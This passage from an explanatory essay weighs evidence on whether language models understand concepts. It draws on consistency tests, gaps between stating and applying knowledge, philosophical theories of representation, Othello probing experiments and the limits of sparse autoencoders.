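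*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study had no human comparison group. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition isn't reliable evidence of understanding even in people. The critique also objects that doubling the scores makes the failures look larger, but it halves even the rates for writing and editing, which the researchers had never doubled. Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection about definitions. When they also required the model to judge several examples correctly before they counted a concept as understood, its performance on further examples improved only modestly.

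Another test measured whether models' answers were consistent. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged their own work in a separate conversation. Without the doubling used in the published scores, their judgments contradicted their earlier answers in 11% of cases overall. GPT-4o's did so in 35% of cases involving literary devices, but those of the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 2% to 3%. The critic, though sceptical of the rest of the work, thought this a promising way to measure deep understanding.

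Newer models still disagree with themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, gave similar tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They corrected for chance like this:

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Adjusted agreement averaged 0.89 when the models judged their own valid examples and 0.67 when they judged their own invalid ones. If chance is one half, those scores correspond to raw agreement of nearly 95% and about 84%. The mean of the two adjusted scores is 0.78, the same as the 2025 models' average on this scale. The concepts came from different sources, so the matching averages don't show that models haven't improved.

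A model can be consistently wrong. For example, it could mistake every sincere refusal for accismus, which is pretending to refuse something one wants. In a medical test, the models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified. But a single model's consistency on a topic didn't predict its mistakes on that topic.

Other studies find a similar gap between stating something and using it. In *CORE* (2025), GPT-4o could usually recite the definition of a mathematical concept that it had just failed to apply. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models that can state what a character believes also use that belief in their reasoning. The gap was large on one test and small on another, and on a third a Qwen model did 7.3 percentage points better on the applied questions. Extra help in the prompt or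 further training recovered part of the loss, although that doesn't prove the models already had the knowledge.

The Potemkin study did not compare models with people, but *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) did, on a related task. People reliably recognised flawed mathematical reasoning even when it came with a valid answer, while the answer tended to sway reasoning models. So at least some of these failures seem unlike human ones. They also affect ordinary questions about books, because a model that explains irony perfectly may still miss it in a chapter.

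### Representations that can be mistaken

Many philosophers think that a state represents something only if it can misrepresent it, as a map can show a coastline in the wrong place. Smoke is a sign of fire but can't misrepresent it. On this view, an internal state of a language model that merely correlates with mentions of Merkel doesn't yet represent her.

Beckmann and Queloz draw on several recent accounts of what else such a state needs. Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026) require it to help cause the model's behaviour concerning Merkel in a way that explains why the model succeeds. Mollo and Millière (2025) explain how the state could be mistaken in terms of its function. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because natural selection favoured hearts for their pumping. Training similarly keeps the internal states that improve a model's predictions. If a state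 was kept because it carried information about Merkel, carrying that information is its function, and it is in error when it responds to a passage about Theresa May.

A sceptic can object that training rewards predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If thousands of websites repeated a false rumour about Merkel, training would select for an internal state that helped the model repeat it. The function of that state might then be to track what people write about Merkel, not Merkel herself. This objection has some force, but what people write about her depends heavily on what she did, so tracking her is a good way to predict it. Developers also train models further to give correct answers.

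The objection is much weaker for a novel. What the text says about Elizabeth Bennet, apart from the lies told by characters such as Wickham, largely determines what is true of her. A state that tracks the text therefore comes close to tracking Elizabeth.

The requirement that a state help to cause behaviour is easier to test. A sceptic might compare a language model to a climate simulation. An expert could find jet streams in the simulation's output, although no variable in the program stands for a jet stream and nobody would say that the program understands them. Similarly, a probe may find patterns in a language model that the model neither represents nor understands.

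Beckmann and Queloz answer with the example of a small model that learned Othello from written moves. Simple probes at first failed to find which squares held black or white discs. They worked almost perfectly once researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, which suggests that the model stored the board in an orderly form. More importantly, when researchers changed the model's record of a disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. The simulated climate has no separate record of a jet stream that researchers could change.

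Even this model seemed to rely less on its record of the board during the last few moves of a game. The researchers suspected that simpler rules were good enough by then. A state can therefore meet the causal requirement early in a game and fail it later. Similarly, whether a state that represents a politician meets the requirement could depend on how difficult the question is.

### Artefacts and fragments

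Much of the evidence for such states comes from sparse autoencoders, the networks that split a model's activations into features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether these features are part of the model or are produced by the autoencoder. People label the features by looking at a sample of texts, so the labels can be wrong. Features may also stop working on texts unlike those used to train the autoencoder.

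The pressure to use as few features as possible causes some problems. One idea may split into several narrower features, and a specific feature can absorb part of a general one. For example, a politician feature might fail to respond to Merkel because a separate Merkel feature already covers her. Anyone who looked only at the politician feature would wrongly conclude that the model didn't class her as a politician.

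The most serious challenge to the method is a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that autoencoders can extract interpretable features even from a transformer with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about politicians or anything else, so a feature that responds neatly to related words is poor evidence of what a model learned in training. Researchers have proposed fixes for several of these problems, but an understandable label alone can't show that a feature is real.

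Interventions are better evidence, since a random network has no correct answers for a feature to control. Some interventions, including Anthropic's swap of France for China and the changes to the Othello board, don't depend on autoencoders, so their results would stand even if autoencoders proved thoroughly unreliable.

A sceptic can accept that the states are real and still deny that they amount to understanding. Chang and colleagues' small models sometimes formed different states for the same thing, and the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. A model could likewise use one state for Merkel to name her party and another, unconnected state to discuss her coalitions. Each state might help cause correct answers and so meet Yetman's and Williams's requirement. But the model would lack understanding in Kvanvig's and Grimm's sense, and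 an experiment that tested one question at a time wouldn't reveal this.
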